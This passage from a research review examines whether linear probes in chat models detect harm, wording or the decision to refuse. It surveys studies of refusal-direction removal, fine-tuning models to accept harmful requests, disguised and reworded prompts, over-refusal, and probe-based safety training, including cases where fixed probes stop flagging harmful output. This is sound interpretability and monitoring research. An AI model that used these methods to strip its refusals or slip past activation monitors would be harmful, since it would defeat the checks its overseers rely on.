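A difference in means also picks up correlated features, although the argument about margins does not apply directly because mean-based methods do not train a probe. Suppose harm shifts activations by a vector a, refusal shifts them by r, and the shifts add. If the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, the difference in mean activations is a + 0.9r between harmful and harmless prompts, and r + 0.9a between refused and answered prompts. If a and r are perpendicular and equally long, these two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.994. Someone who compared them would probably conclude that harm and refusal were the same thing in the model, even though a and r are perpendicular.

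Some methods deal with this by using both the concept labels and the task labels. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the concept and task directions together, because a probe trained on the concept alone may include task features. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a constraint to LEACE's optimisation problem, so that the change equalises the average activations of the concept's classes without altering the covariance between activations and the task label.

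He and colleagues prove that no such method can fully separate two correlated labels while also erasing one of them overall. Suppose an edit makes harm linearly unreadable across all prompts but keeps a linear difference between refused and answered prompts. If harm and refusal are correlated, harm must still covary with the activations within at least one of these two groups. The constraint that preserves task information, in this case refusal, guarantees this because it keeps the difference between refused and answered prompts.

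In their medical example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide is a chest tube, which most often accompanies one. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of about 0.89. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the embeddings did worse than that, so the embeddings would pass a common privacy check. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. *Null It Out* had raised the same possibility for gender, which might stay detectable among nurses even when it was undetectable across all professions.

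The alternative that He and colleagues propose removes the concept's difference in means within each task group. If it were applied to harm and refusal, a linear probe could no longer read harm within the refused prompts or within the answered ones, at least on the fitting data. A harm probe run on all prompts would still succeed as long as refused and answered prompts differed, because refusal itself predicts harm. The overall probe score and the scores within each group can therefore support opposite conclusions about the same activations. If a study reports only the overall score, readers cannot tell whether it reflects harm or refusal.

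## What probes read in unedited models: harm, wording or the decision to refuse

In an ordinary chat model, harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may be detecting harm, the coming refusal, or just words that are more common in harmful prompts. A probe that detects any of these will score high on ordinary test prompts, but their scores can differ greatly after a weight edit. A probe that detects the coming refusal should fail once the model stops refusing, while one that detects vocabulary will work on almost any model that still processes the prompt.

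Distinguishing these readings requires harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. These are the off-diagonal cells in a two-by-two table of harm against refusal. In the earlier example, where the shifts for harm and refusal were perpendicular and equally long, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts was one part harm and 0.9 parts refusal. The last column below shows each group's score along that direction.

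| Prompts | Pure harm probe | Pure refusal probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Harmful, answered | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the random variation within each group is a quarter of each shift, this mixed probe has an AUROC of 0.997 for harm on the ordinary mix of prompts, but only 0.58 on the off-diagonal prompts alone. On those prompts, a pure harm probe would have an AUROC near 1 for harm, and a pure refusal probe would have an AUROC near 0 for harm. The harm and refusal labels are opposites there, so a probe's AUROCs for the two labels always add up to 1.

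An ordinary set of 200 prompts has only about ten that are either harmful but answered or harmless but refused. Researchers have to collect more from datasets that the model handles badly, so the two groups usually come from different sources with different wording.

### Two token positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an off-diagonal test on Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. The test uses activations from the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template that follows, just before the reply. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction.

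Without the template tokens after the instruction, the models refused fewer of AdvBench's harmful prompts. Llama 3's refusal rate fell the most, from 96.0% to 58.9%. This suggests that much of the refusal forms while the model processes the template. However, removing those tokens also produces a format that chat training didn't cover, which alone might weaken refusal.

For each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused (μ_HR) and of harmless prompts that it answered (μ_BC). They then scored every other prompt by which average its activation h was closer to:

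s = cos(h, μ_HR) − cos(h, μ_BC)

A positive score puts the prompt with the refused harmful ones. Both averages come from prompts that the model handled correctly, so the score alone could reflect either harm or refusal. Prompts that the model handled incorrectly separate the two. At the last instruction token, harmful prompts that the models had answered scored positive on average and harmless prompts that they had refused scored negative, across the layers of all three models, so the activations there group by harm. At the last template token, the pattern reversed and the prompts grouped by whether the model refused them. This reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

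These are group averages, and the results for individual prompts are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that averages s over all layers at the last instruction token and classifies a prompt as harmful if the average is positive. They tested it on harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench that each model had answered and on harmless prompts from XSTest that it had refused.

| Model | Refusal with template tokens | Refusal without them | Answered harmful prompts scored as harmful | Refused harmless prompts scored as harmless |
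|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 91.6% |

A detector that read only refusal would get nearly all of these off-diagonal prompts wrong. Averaged over the two groups, the harm score got 97% right on Llama 2, 69% on Llama 3 and 73% on Qwen2, where guessing would give 50%. So the score follows harm more than refusal, but only on Llama 2 does it do so cleanly. The cut-off may be partly to blame, since Zhao and colleagues set it at zero and say that zero may not be the best value. The choice of prompts may matter too. Models probably answer the milder or more ambiguous harmful requests, and a good harm score *should* be lower for those. (The score also barely moved when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, a result that belongs with the other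 edited models.)

### Are the two directions really different?

Zhao and colleagues took the difference in means at each position and found that the harmfulness and refusal directions had a low cosine similarity, around 0.1 on Llama 2. Several other papers report similar results. *HARC* (2026) finds the separation in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverge most in late layers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the cosine is 0.16 for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies a multilingual model and compares the harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. The cosine between the two stays within 0.10 of zero at every layer, while the size of the change grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

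A low cosine between two directions is weaker evidence that they represent different concepts when the directions come from different tokens. The end of an instruction and the end of a template play different roles in the text, so a model may encode the same concept differently at each. Even at the same token, two differences in means can have a cosine of 0.994 although the underlying shifts are perpendicular, as in the earlier example. The cosine therefore depends heavily on which token and which prompts are used.

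Zhao and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment they call reply inversion. It uses steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. On Llama 3, steering harmless prompts along either direction made the model refuse them, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. Because both directions caused refusals, this result doesn't distinguish them. So they appended a question to each prompt, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The answer that sounds like a refusal now means that the model judged the prompt harmless.

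When the original request was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the request was harmful, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues' other conclusion, that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgement of harm, is less clear. Steering towards refusal makes words like "No" more likely however harmful the model judges the prompt to be. If steering also made the model judge the prompt as more harmful, the higher probability of "No" could hide that effect.

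The last template token also holds information about harm, not only the decision to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the final prompt token to tell ten categories of harm apart, using only harmful prompts. The average AUROC on 982 test prompts was 0.937, against 0.497 with shuffled labels. Topic words may explain some of that result, but a signal for refusal alone couldn't separate hate speech from harassment. Lee and colleagues' harm probes also did well at the last token. Zhao and colleagues' result concerns which difference dominates at each position, and a probe trained on harm labels can still detect harm at the last template token.

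### Prompts that score as dangerous and still get an answer

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) count how often a harm probe's reading disagrees with the model's behaviour. They trained a separate probe on each layer's activation at the final input token. On held-out prompts, the AUROC reached 0.946 at layer 16. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive danger score at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer.

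Li and Harris study models that save computation by skipping layers for some tokens, mainly FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, FlexiDepth gave harmful responses to 41.67% of harmful prompts, compared with 8.33% for the full model. The 62 prompts seem to come from a model whose refusal the layer-skipping had already weakened, so they don't show how often an ordinary chat model fails.

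The count also has no comparison group. Measuring how well the harm score predicts refusal would require the number of positive-scoring prompts the model refused and the number of negative-scoring prompts it answered. If nearly all 200 prompts scored positive, the score may not help predict which ones the model will refuse. The 62 cases do show that a positive harm score isn't sufficient for refusal, even in a model whose harm probe ranks prompts almost perfectly.

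### Wording

Off-diagonal prompts, which are either harmful but answered or harmless but refused, separate harm from refusal, but they can't rule out that a probe is reading wording. In earlier tests, Wang and colleagues found that their harm probes failed on unfamiliar harmful datasets, and that classifiers based on word counts did almost as well as the probes on familiar ones. They then varied the prompts' content and phrasing separately.

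GPT-4o first rewrote each harmful prompt as a harmless one with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased those harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17% of them, and in one case none, although the content was as harmless as before. The probes had evidently learned a way of phrasing requests. They had also learned alarming vocabulary, since they flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process.

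Wang and colleagues conclude that probing captures superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. Their experiments support this for the probes they trained, but are much weaker evidence about what the models represent. Each probe learned to separate a malicious dataset from a general-purpose one like Alpaca. Those datasets differ in phrasing, topic and harm, so training did not favor harm over phrasing as the basis for telling them apart.

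Grammatical form may explain some of the failures on new datasets. Some of the probes were trained with the questions in ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful class and Alpaca's mostly imperative instructions as the harmless class. AdvBench's harmful prompts are also imperatives, so a probe that had learned to classify questions as malicious would miss them. These probes flagged between 0.4% and 15.2% of AdvBench's prompts.

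When a dataset matches the wording of the two classes, probes do detect more than wording, as in Tsatsos's comparison with text classifiers on XSTest. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest this. Of the XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused, their score classed 78.5 to 100% as harmless, despite the alarming words. This doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' seemingly opposite result on the same benchmark, because the two studies used different methods, training prompts and subsets of XSTest. Zhao and colleagues averaged over all layers at the end of the instruction, while Wang and colleagues mainly trained a support vector machine (another linear classifier, in its simplest form) on the last layer.

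Wording also affects Zhao and colleagues' score. When persuasive rewording led the model to accept a harmful request, the score marked the request as harmful in only 41.6% of cases on Llama 2, 65.0% on Llama 3 and 75.0% on Qwen2.

### A withdrawn harm probe

The failed probe in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, mentioned earlier, initially appeared to succeed, but the researchers later withdrew the result. They had found that models stop distinguishing harmful from harmless requests when the text is disguised, for example by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 99 of 100 harmful requests and 99 of 100 harmless ones when they were disguised this way. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had lost the distinction internally or still had it but didn't use it.

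The setting suits a harm probe because, if the model refuses both classes equally, refusal can't help the probe tell them apart. The researchers fitted a harm direction on activations from the plain prompts and applied it unchanged to the disguised ones. It separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on all four models, which would have meant that the information about harm was intact and the models were not using it.

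But the disguised prompts were versions of the prompts the researchers had used to fit the direction. If a model can decode the disguise, the activation for a disguised prompt lies near the activation for its plain version, so a direction that had only memorised which of the 200 prompts were harmful would still score well. When the researchers kept the test prompts out of the fitting, AUROC dropped to between 0.618 and 0.811, below what the same kind of probe achieved on unseen plain prompts. With training sets of equal size, including the plain versions of the test prompts raised AUROC by 0.19 to 0.38.

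Even the lower figures need a further control for prompt length. In JailbreakBench, where each harmless prompt matches a harmful one in theme, the harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. Length alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.654, which is higher than the weakest held-out result.

Judging by the held-out scores, the disguise may damage the representation of harm, but the researchers don't claim this, because 100 prompts per class are too few and they ran no causal test. Their shuffled-label tests had not caught the error. They point out that it can affect any probe that is fitted in one condition and tested on the same items in another. A study has this design if it fits a probe before a weight edit and tests it on the same prompts afterward.

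### More than one kind of refusal

So far "refusal" has meant declining a harmful request, and a probe trained on such refusals may not detect other kinds. Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions and over-refusal. In Gemma-2-9B-IT the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for refusals on safety and policy grounds clustered together, separately from those for refusals due to missing abilities or information.

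For ten of the eleven categories, Joad and colleagues computed the refusal direction by subtracting an average over harmless prompts, drawn from a shared pool, from the category's average. If two category averages are equally far from the harmless average, the cosine between their directions is 0.5 exactly when they are also that far from each other. The typical cosines of about 0.5 therefore mean that two kinds of refused prompt differ from each other about as much as either differs from harmless prompts. Much of the difference between the two kinds could be topic.

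In the behavioural tests, which are more informative, steering along any of the eleven directions raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, so the directions share an effect on the output. Removing the safety direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that they lacked the ability or information to fulfil. A model can therefore lose one kind of refusal and keep another, and a probe for the first kind could miss the one that remains.

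Over-refusal seems to be the least uniform. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five kinds of task involving alarming text, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment. When the model wrongly refused, its activations stayed close to those for the same task answered normally, rather than moving to a common refusal region. The over-refusal direction varied from task to task, and the average direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17.

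The paper also reports how many principal components (the perpendicular directions along which data vary most) are needed to cover 80% of the variance in each group's activations. Over-refusals needed substantially more than refusals of harmful requests, which the paper presents as a sign that over-refusal occupies more dimensions. But the count covers all the variation among the refused prompts, including differences unrelated to refusing, such as those between translation and sentiment analysis. A more varied set of prompts would need more components even if refusal itself were a single direction, so the variation in direction between tasks is the stronger argument.

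Differences in wording can easily affect such comparisons. One of the paper's probes separates over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests with nearly perfect accuracy from layer 1 onwards, before the model has done much processing. The paper warns that this may reflect differences between the source datasets.

Models also differ in what their refusals depend on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examines four models. Refusal follows harm in OLMo and GPT-OSS, though the evidence is causal for OLMo and only correlational for GPT-OSS. In a third model, refusal follows broader moral content, and the result for the fourth is unclear. A harm probe that predicts refusal well in one model may therefore predict it poorly in another.

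### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so whether it refuses may not be determined by the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by resampling text, without a probe. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. On all four models, answers from the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers from different chains did. For some prompts, the outcome depended almost entirely on which chain the model wrote.

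If a model refuses a request in half of its reasoning chains, the prompt has no single refusal label, and no probe reading taken before the chain begins can predict whether the model will refuse in a particular run.

To find when the outcome was settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these highly variable prompts per model, cut the chains after each sentence, and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was mostly settled within the first few sentences, often after the first. Of two opening sentences with almost the same meaning, one could lead to refusal in every continuation and the other to compliance in nearly every one. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. They chose these prompts because the outcome depended so much on the chain, so the timing may differ on other prompts.

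In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a probe's score from token to token. In models that often answer harmful requests, the score rose and stayed high through most of the thinking, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which are the fixed template that closes the chain of thought. Models with better safety behaviour showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model then suppresses.

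Their training data alone can't support that interpretation. The positive examples were refusals of AdvBench prompts and the negative ones were answers to ordinary chat prompts. The probe therefore saw no harmful prompts that were answered and no harmless prompts that were refused, and it may have been reading harm during the thinking. The experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, which also used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, make this more likely. If that model's outcome is often settled after a sentence or two, a score that stays high until the closing template in runs that end in compliance probably doesn't measure the decision. This is an inference, because the two studies used different prompts.

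At the closing template, the probe's score agrees with what the models go on to do. Of the positions that Yin and colleagues probed, this one is the most likely to show the decision whether to refuse. The result resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that chat models group prompts by refusal at the last template token. Testing the probe at that position on harmful requests that the same reasoning model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would show whether it can tell the two outcomes apart when harm is the same in both.

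## Probes retrained on the edited model, set against refusal rates

A probe trained on an unedited chat model may be detecting harm, wording or the coming refusal, and so may a new probe trained after a weight edit. But the edit can separate refusal from the harm and wording that normally accompany it. If the refusal rate drops to zero and the new probe still scores as well as the old one did, the new probe can't be relying on the coming refusal.

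Four studies allow a version of this comparison. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson measured three chat models before and after a narrow edit along each model's refusal direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started from models that seldom refused and trained them to give safer answers. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. Shah and colleagues removed directions from the activations while the model ran. This isn't a weight edit, but the same question about retrained probes applies.

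| Study | Model and change | Probe label | Position | Test set | Probe score, before → after | Behaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo-3-7B, narrow edit | Moral content | Not stated | Size not stated | Accuracy 1.0 → 1.0 | Refusal 57.5% → 0% |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Qwen2.5-7B, narrow edit | Moral content | Not stated | Size not stated | Accuracy 1.0 → 1.0 | Refusal 100% → 0% |
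| Reblitz-Richardson | Llama-3.1-8B, narrow edit | Moral content | Not stated | Size not stated | Accuracy 1.0 → 1.0 | Refusal 90% → 47.5% |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes* | Llama 3 8B with refusals already removed, safety training | Harmful or harmless response | Response tokens | 250 responses per class | AUROC 0.89 → 0.87 to 0.90 | Harm score 0.76 → 0.05 to 0.22; explicit refusals at most 1% afterwards |
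| *Alignment via Training Against Probes* | Mistral 7B, safety training | Harmful or harmless response | Response tokens | 250 responses per class | AUROC 0.88 → 0.85 to 0.87 | Harm score 0.73 → 0.01 to 0.06; explicit refusals at most 1% afterwards |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chat model, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests | Harmful or harmless request | Last instruction token | Held-out harmful requests | "Almost unchanged" | Begins to accept them |
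| Shah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, directions removed from activations | One kind of harm, or harmless | All tokens, attention outputs | A tenth of the data | Mean accuracy 0.90 → high again | Safe responses 89% → 91% |

Only Zhao and colleagues took both measurements on the same kind of prompt. The other studies measured the probe score on one set of texts and behaviour on another, so the table can't show whether the probe's prediction changed on the same prompts that the edited model stopped refusing. None of the probes was trained on refusal labels.

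### A probe that cannot score any higher

Reblitz-Richardson's probes detect moral content. The paper illustrates this with pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one about a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist and one about a driver who slows down for a traffic light. After the edit, new probes for each category of moral concern still had an accuracy of 1.0 on all three models, and the moral representation still occupied five dimensions. Refusal fell to zero on two models and by about half on the third.

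These results show that the edit left moral content linearly readable, but not that any part of refusal survived. A model can represent the difference between helping a cyclist and waiting at a light without having learned to decline a request. OLMo, whose developers release checkpoints from throughout its training, provides direct evidence of this. The moral-content probe scored 100% at all 25 checkpoints the paper tested, including those from before any chat training. Later fine-tuning turned the moral directions by about 40 degrees, but the score didn't reflect this because a retrained probe finds the new directions.

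An accuracy of 1.0 can also hide partial damage. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class and the two class averages are 10 standard deviations apart. With the cut-off midway between them, the probe makes about one error in 3.5 million. If an edit halves the distance, the probe's true accuracy is 99.4%, but its measured accuracy on a test set of 100 texts will still be 1.0 more often than not.

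Llama's results suggest that something like this may have happened. Besides training probes, Reblitz-Richardson asked each model to choose between moral judgements on 48 scenarios. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604 after the edit (from 36 correct answers to 29). Changes of the same size along random directions left it at 0.747 on average, with a spread of 0.007, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. OLMo went from 0.75 to 0.79 and Qwen from 0.875 to 0.812, both within the range of their random controls.

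Llama's moral judgement declined before its refusal rate did. At half strength, the edit had lowered the moral judgement score by 0.083 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.17), while the refusal rate was unchanged at 90%. At full strength, the score had fallen by 0.146, yet the probe's accuracy was the same as before the edit. The edit may have damaged the representation of moral content, with the texts being too easy for the probe's accuracy to drop. Or it may have damaged how later layers use that representation, which a probe can't detect however accurate it is. A harder set of texts, on which the original model scored 0.8 or 0.9, would help to tell these apart.

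The refusal rates are all multiples of one fortieth, which suggests that the test set had 40 harmful requests or a small multiple of that. With 40 requests, a measured rate of "0.000" is compatible with a model that still refuses one harmful request in twelve, and Llama's 47.5% would have a 95% interval of about 33 to 63%. The rate also depends on the requests and the test setup. Before any edit, OLMo refused 25% of a mixture of borderline and harmful requests, 57.5% of the held-out harmful ones, and 62% of those same harmful requests in a different setup. For Llama, the edit was more thorough on borderline requests, where compliance rose from 70% to 95%, than the refusal rate on harmful ones suggests.

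An aggregate rate can also hide changes in individual decisions. In a separate test on OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at one layer without changing the weights. The refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. The model changed its decision on 50 of 100 requests, refusing 33 that it had previously answered and answering 17 that it had previously refused. All of the changed responses were coherent, and removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. If the two kinds of change had been equally common, the refusal rate would have stayed at 62% even though half of the decisions had changed.

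### Safer answers without refusals

The Zurich and Tübingen study attempted the opposite change. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its refusals in an earlier edit and tried to make it safe without showing it any examples of refusals. They also used Mistral 7B Instruct, which had received little safety training.

Their method uses a probe as the teacher. They first fit a harm probe on the activations of 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which annotators have marked responses as safe or unsafe. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model then answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scores every token of its answers. If a token's score is z, where a positive value means harmful, the training loss for that token is

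max(0, 1 + z).

The loss is zero once the score is at or below −1, so training pushes the activations to the harmless side of the boundary with some margin and then stops. A second term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary prompts. In most of the successful runs, the researchers updated the probe after every step to keep up with the changing activations. Fixed probes stopped flagging harmful text while the model kept producing it. The researchers ran the procedure with a single linear probe and with a set of 16 nonlinear ones. They chose the checkpoint that gave the least harmful answers among those that kept at least 95% of the starting model's score on general benchmarks.

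Behaviour changed a great deal. The study scored answers to 40 harmful prompts with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives. The scores were approximately 0.09 for the original Llama model, 0.76 for the version without refusals, 0.22 for the version retrained with the linear probe, and 0.05 for the version retrained with the nonlinear set. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* elsewhere gives 0.35 and 0.13 for what appear to be the same two retrained checkpoints.

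Yet explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses at the selected checkpoints. The Llama model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by explaining that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but had placeholders where the instructions should be, and many were broken, especially from Mistral. One reply to a request for fake customer reviews was a list of numbers counting up to 61. Measuring only refusals would therefore make this training look ineffective, but counting every safe answer as a refusal would make it look as if the training had restored refusal almost completely.

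The retrained harm probe's AUROC barely changed through all of this. It was 0.89 on the Llama model without refusals, 0.90 after training against the linear probe and 0.87 after training against the nonlinear set. With 250 responses per class, an AUROC of 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.015, so sampling alone would produce changes close to this size. On three further datasets, the Llama scores moved by no more than 0.02. The largest drop in these tests was on Mistral, from 0.97 to 0.91 on one dataset. The study gives no score for the original, unedited Llama, so it can't show how removing the refusals affected the probe, only what happened afterwards.

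The stability is less surprising given what the main test measures. Instead of writing its own responses, the model reads harmful and harmless ones from BeaverTails, which are the same before and after training. A high AUROC therefore means that the model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text it is given. A model needs this ability to understand language in general, and there is little reason to expect it to disappear when the model learns to write recipes instead of bomb instructions. The reported figure is also the best across all layers, so it can hide losses at individual layers. In runs that trained a new probe from scratch at every step, the study did find that some later layers became harder to probe.

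In the study's own example, a freshly trained probe scored one of the harmless "bomb" recipes token by token, and its highest scores fell on the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that had only learned to detect alarming words would also score that word highly. A text-only baseline on the BeaverTails responses would show how much of the 0.89 depends on the model.

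The trained models almost never refused, so a refusal-removing edit had little effect on them. Such an edit raised the original Llama's harm score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with continually updated probes by −0.03 to +0.07. However, fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama model trained with the nonlinear set from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama stayed at 0.12. Before this fine-tuning, the refusal rate was near zero for the trained model and high for the original, and neither rate would have predicted which model would become dangerous.

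The same procedure, applied to dishonesty, also improved the model's behaviour while the probe score barely changed. On Qwen3-14B, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to between 63% and 70% for the two main probe types, and the AUROC of a newly trained dishonesty probe stayed at 0.98 to 0.99.

### Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested a more familiar kind of edit. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples in which the model agrees to a harmful request. They then tested the models on held-out harmful requests, using the harmfulness score described earlier, which compares each request with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one. The models began to accept the held-out requests, but the harmfulness score was "almost unchanged" even after training on 400 examples.

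This study comes closest of the four to a direct test because it uses harmful requests, takes the score at the position where harm dominates, and measures the score and the behaviour on the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly affects the style of the response and has little effect on how the model represents the request internally. From this, they argue for using the model's own activations to monitor for harmful requests, since the monitor would keep working after this kind of attack.

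It is less clear whether the score still separates harmful from harmless requests, because the result is an average over harmful requests only. If fine-tuning had raised the scores of harmless requests to the same level, that average would look just as stable even though the score could no longer distinguish the two classes. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happened, but an AUROC on both classes would rule it out. The interpretation also depends on which model supplied the two class averages, which the main text doesn't specify. If Zhao and colleagues recomputed them after fine-tuning, the result resembles that of a retrained probe. If they kept the original averages, the result is stronger, because it would mean that harmful requests still lie in the same place.

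Zhao and colleagues add that they saw similar results for the refusal representation, which is harder to fit with their other findings. In the unedited models, activations at the last template token grouped prompts by whether the model refused them, including prompts it handled wrongly. If fine-tuned models accept harmful requests while their activations at that token still resemble those of refused ones, the refusal score no longer tracks behaviour. A probe validated on the original model as a measure of the refusal decision may therefore stop measuring it after the edit. The tests also covered only up to 400 examples, and longer fine-tuning could change more.

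### Training another probe after removing the first

Shah and colleagues retrained their probes for 55 kinds of harm, and these again scored highly, as expected from the mathematics of linear erasure. To test behaviour, they removed all 55 directions at five layers while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. Llama Guard rated 89% of the answers safe without the removal and 91% with it. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

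The model was about as safe without the information the 55 probes had used. Shah and colleagues suggest that harm has further dimensions, which the removal didn't reach. The model may also never have used these directions to decide how to respond, or the probes may have found the wrong ones.

There are good reasons to doubt the probes' reliability. Shah and colleagues split the ten prompts per class 80–10–10 into training, validation and test data. If they split by prompt, each probe had two test prompts. If they split by token, the test tokens came from prompts also used in training. Mean test accuracy was 0.90, but the probes together achieved only 0.65 on outside data, which consisted of harmful prompts from HarmBench and school maths problems. The ten words that the weapons probe scored highest at layer 16 included "Talal", "the" and "Halifax".

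The 55 directions were also nearly parallel. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length, and after the removal a single new direction accounted for at least 84% at every layer. Shah and colleagues took this as evidence that harm occupies very few dimensions. But every probe was apparently trained to separate its harmful prompts from the same ten Alpaca prompts, so much of the similarity between the directions may come from those ten prompts.

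### What relation the numbers support

None of the four studies proposes that a retrained probe's score rises and falls with the refusal rate, and their data don't suggest it does, so they give researchers no basis for estimating one from the other. In Reblitz-Richardson's six measurements, the probe's accuracy is 1.0 at refusal rates of 0, 47.5, 57.5, 90 and 100%.

The safety-training study has more models to compare because it combines two types of probe with three ways of updating them. Including the starting point, there are seven Llama models, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.90 and harm scores between 0.05 and 0.76. The correlation between AUROC and harm score, calculated from the published values, is about 0.09. For the seven Mistral models it is about 0.35, where a positive value means that higher AUROCs go with more harmful answers. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about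 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

In the one model with figures for individual prompts, the link between representation and behaviour is also weak. Before any edit, OLMo complied with borderline requests 77% of the time when their moral content was detectable in its activations, and 73% when it wasn't. A probe for harm rather than moral content might predict behaviour better.

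Refusal does constrain how readable harm can be, but only from below. Treat the refusal itself as a classifier that scores a prompt 1 if the model refuses it and 0 if the model answers. If the model refuses a share r_H of harmful prompts and r_B of harmless ones, and ties count as half, this classifier has an AUROC of

(1 + r_H − r_B) / 2.

Whatever determines whether the model refuses must contain at least that much information about harm, so the best possible classifier with access to all of it scores at least as high. For a model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones, this floor is 0.95. If an edit cuts refusal of harmful prompts to 47.5%, as happened with Llama, the floor drops to 0.74, and at zero refusals it is 0.5, which is no constraint. The classifier's score need not fall with the floor. In the earlier example with eleven coordinates, the floor went from 0.84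 to 0.5 when refusal disappeared, while the best linear probe's AUROC hardly changed.

Refusal can also stay high while linear separation collapses, for example when a model refuses everything. In the formula, r_H then equals r_B, so the floor is 0.5 and the activations need not distinguish harm at all. The disguised prompts described earlier come close to this case. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused nearly all of them, harmful or harmless, and a harm direction separated unseen disguised prompts less well than plain ones. However, the researchers had changed the prompts, not the weights, and they reused the direction from plain prompts instead of retraining it.

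It would be more interesting if a model kept refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones even though a linear probe at some layer had fallen to chance. The model's activations would still have to contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, so that information would be at another layer or token position, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. None of the four studies contains an example. The experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closest, because safe behaviour persisted after they removed everything their first probes had used. But new probes could still separate the prompts after a single direction was removed, and Shah and colleagues didn't report retraining probes after removing all 55.

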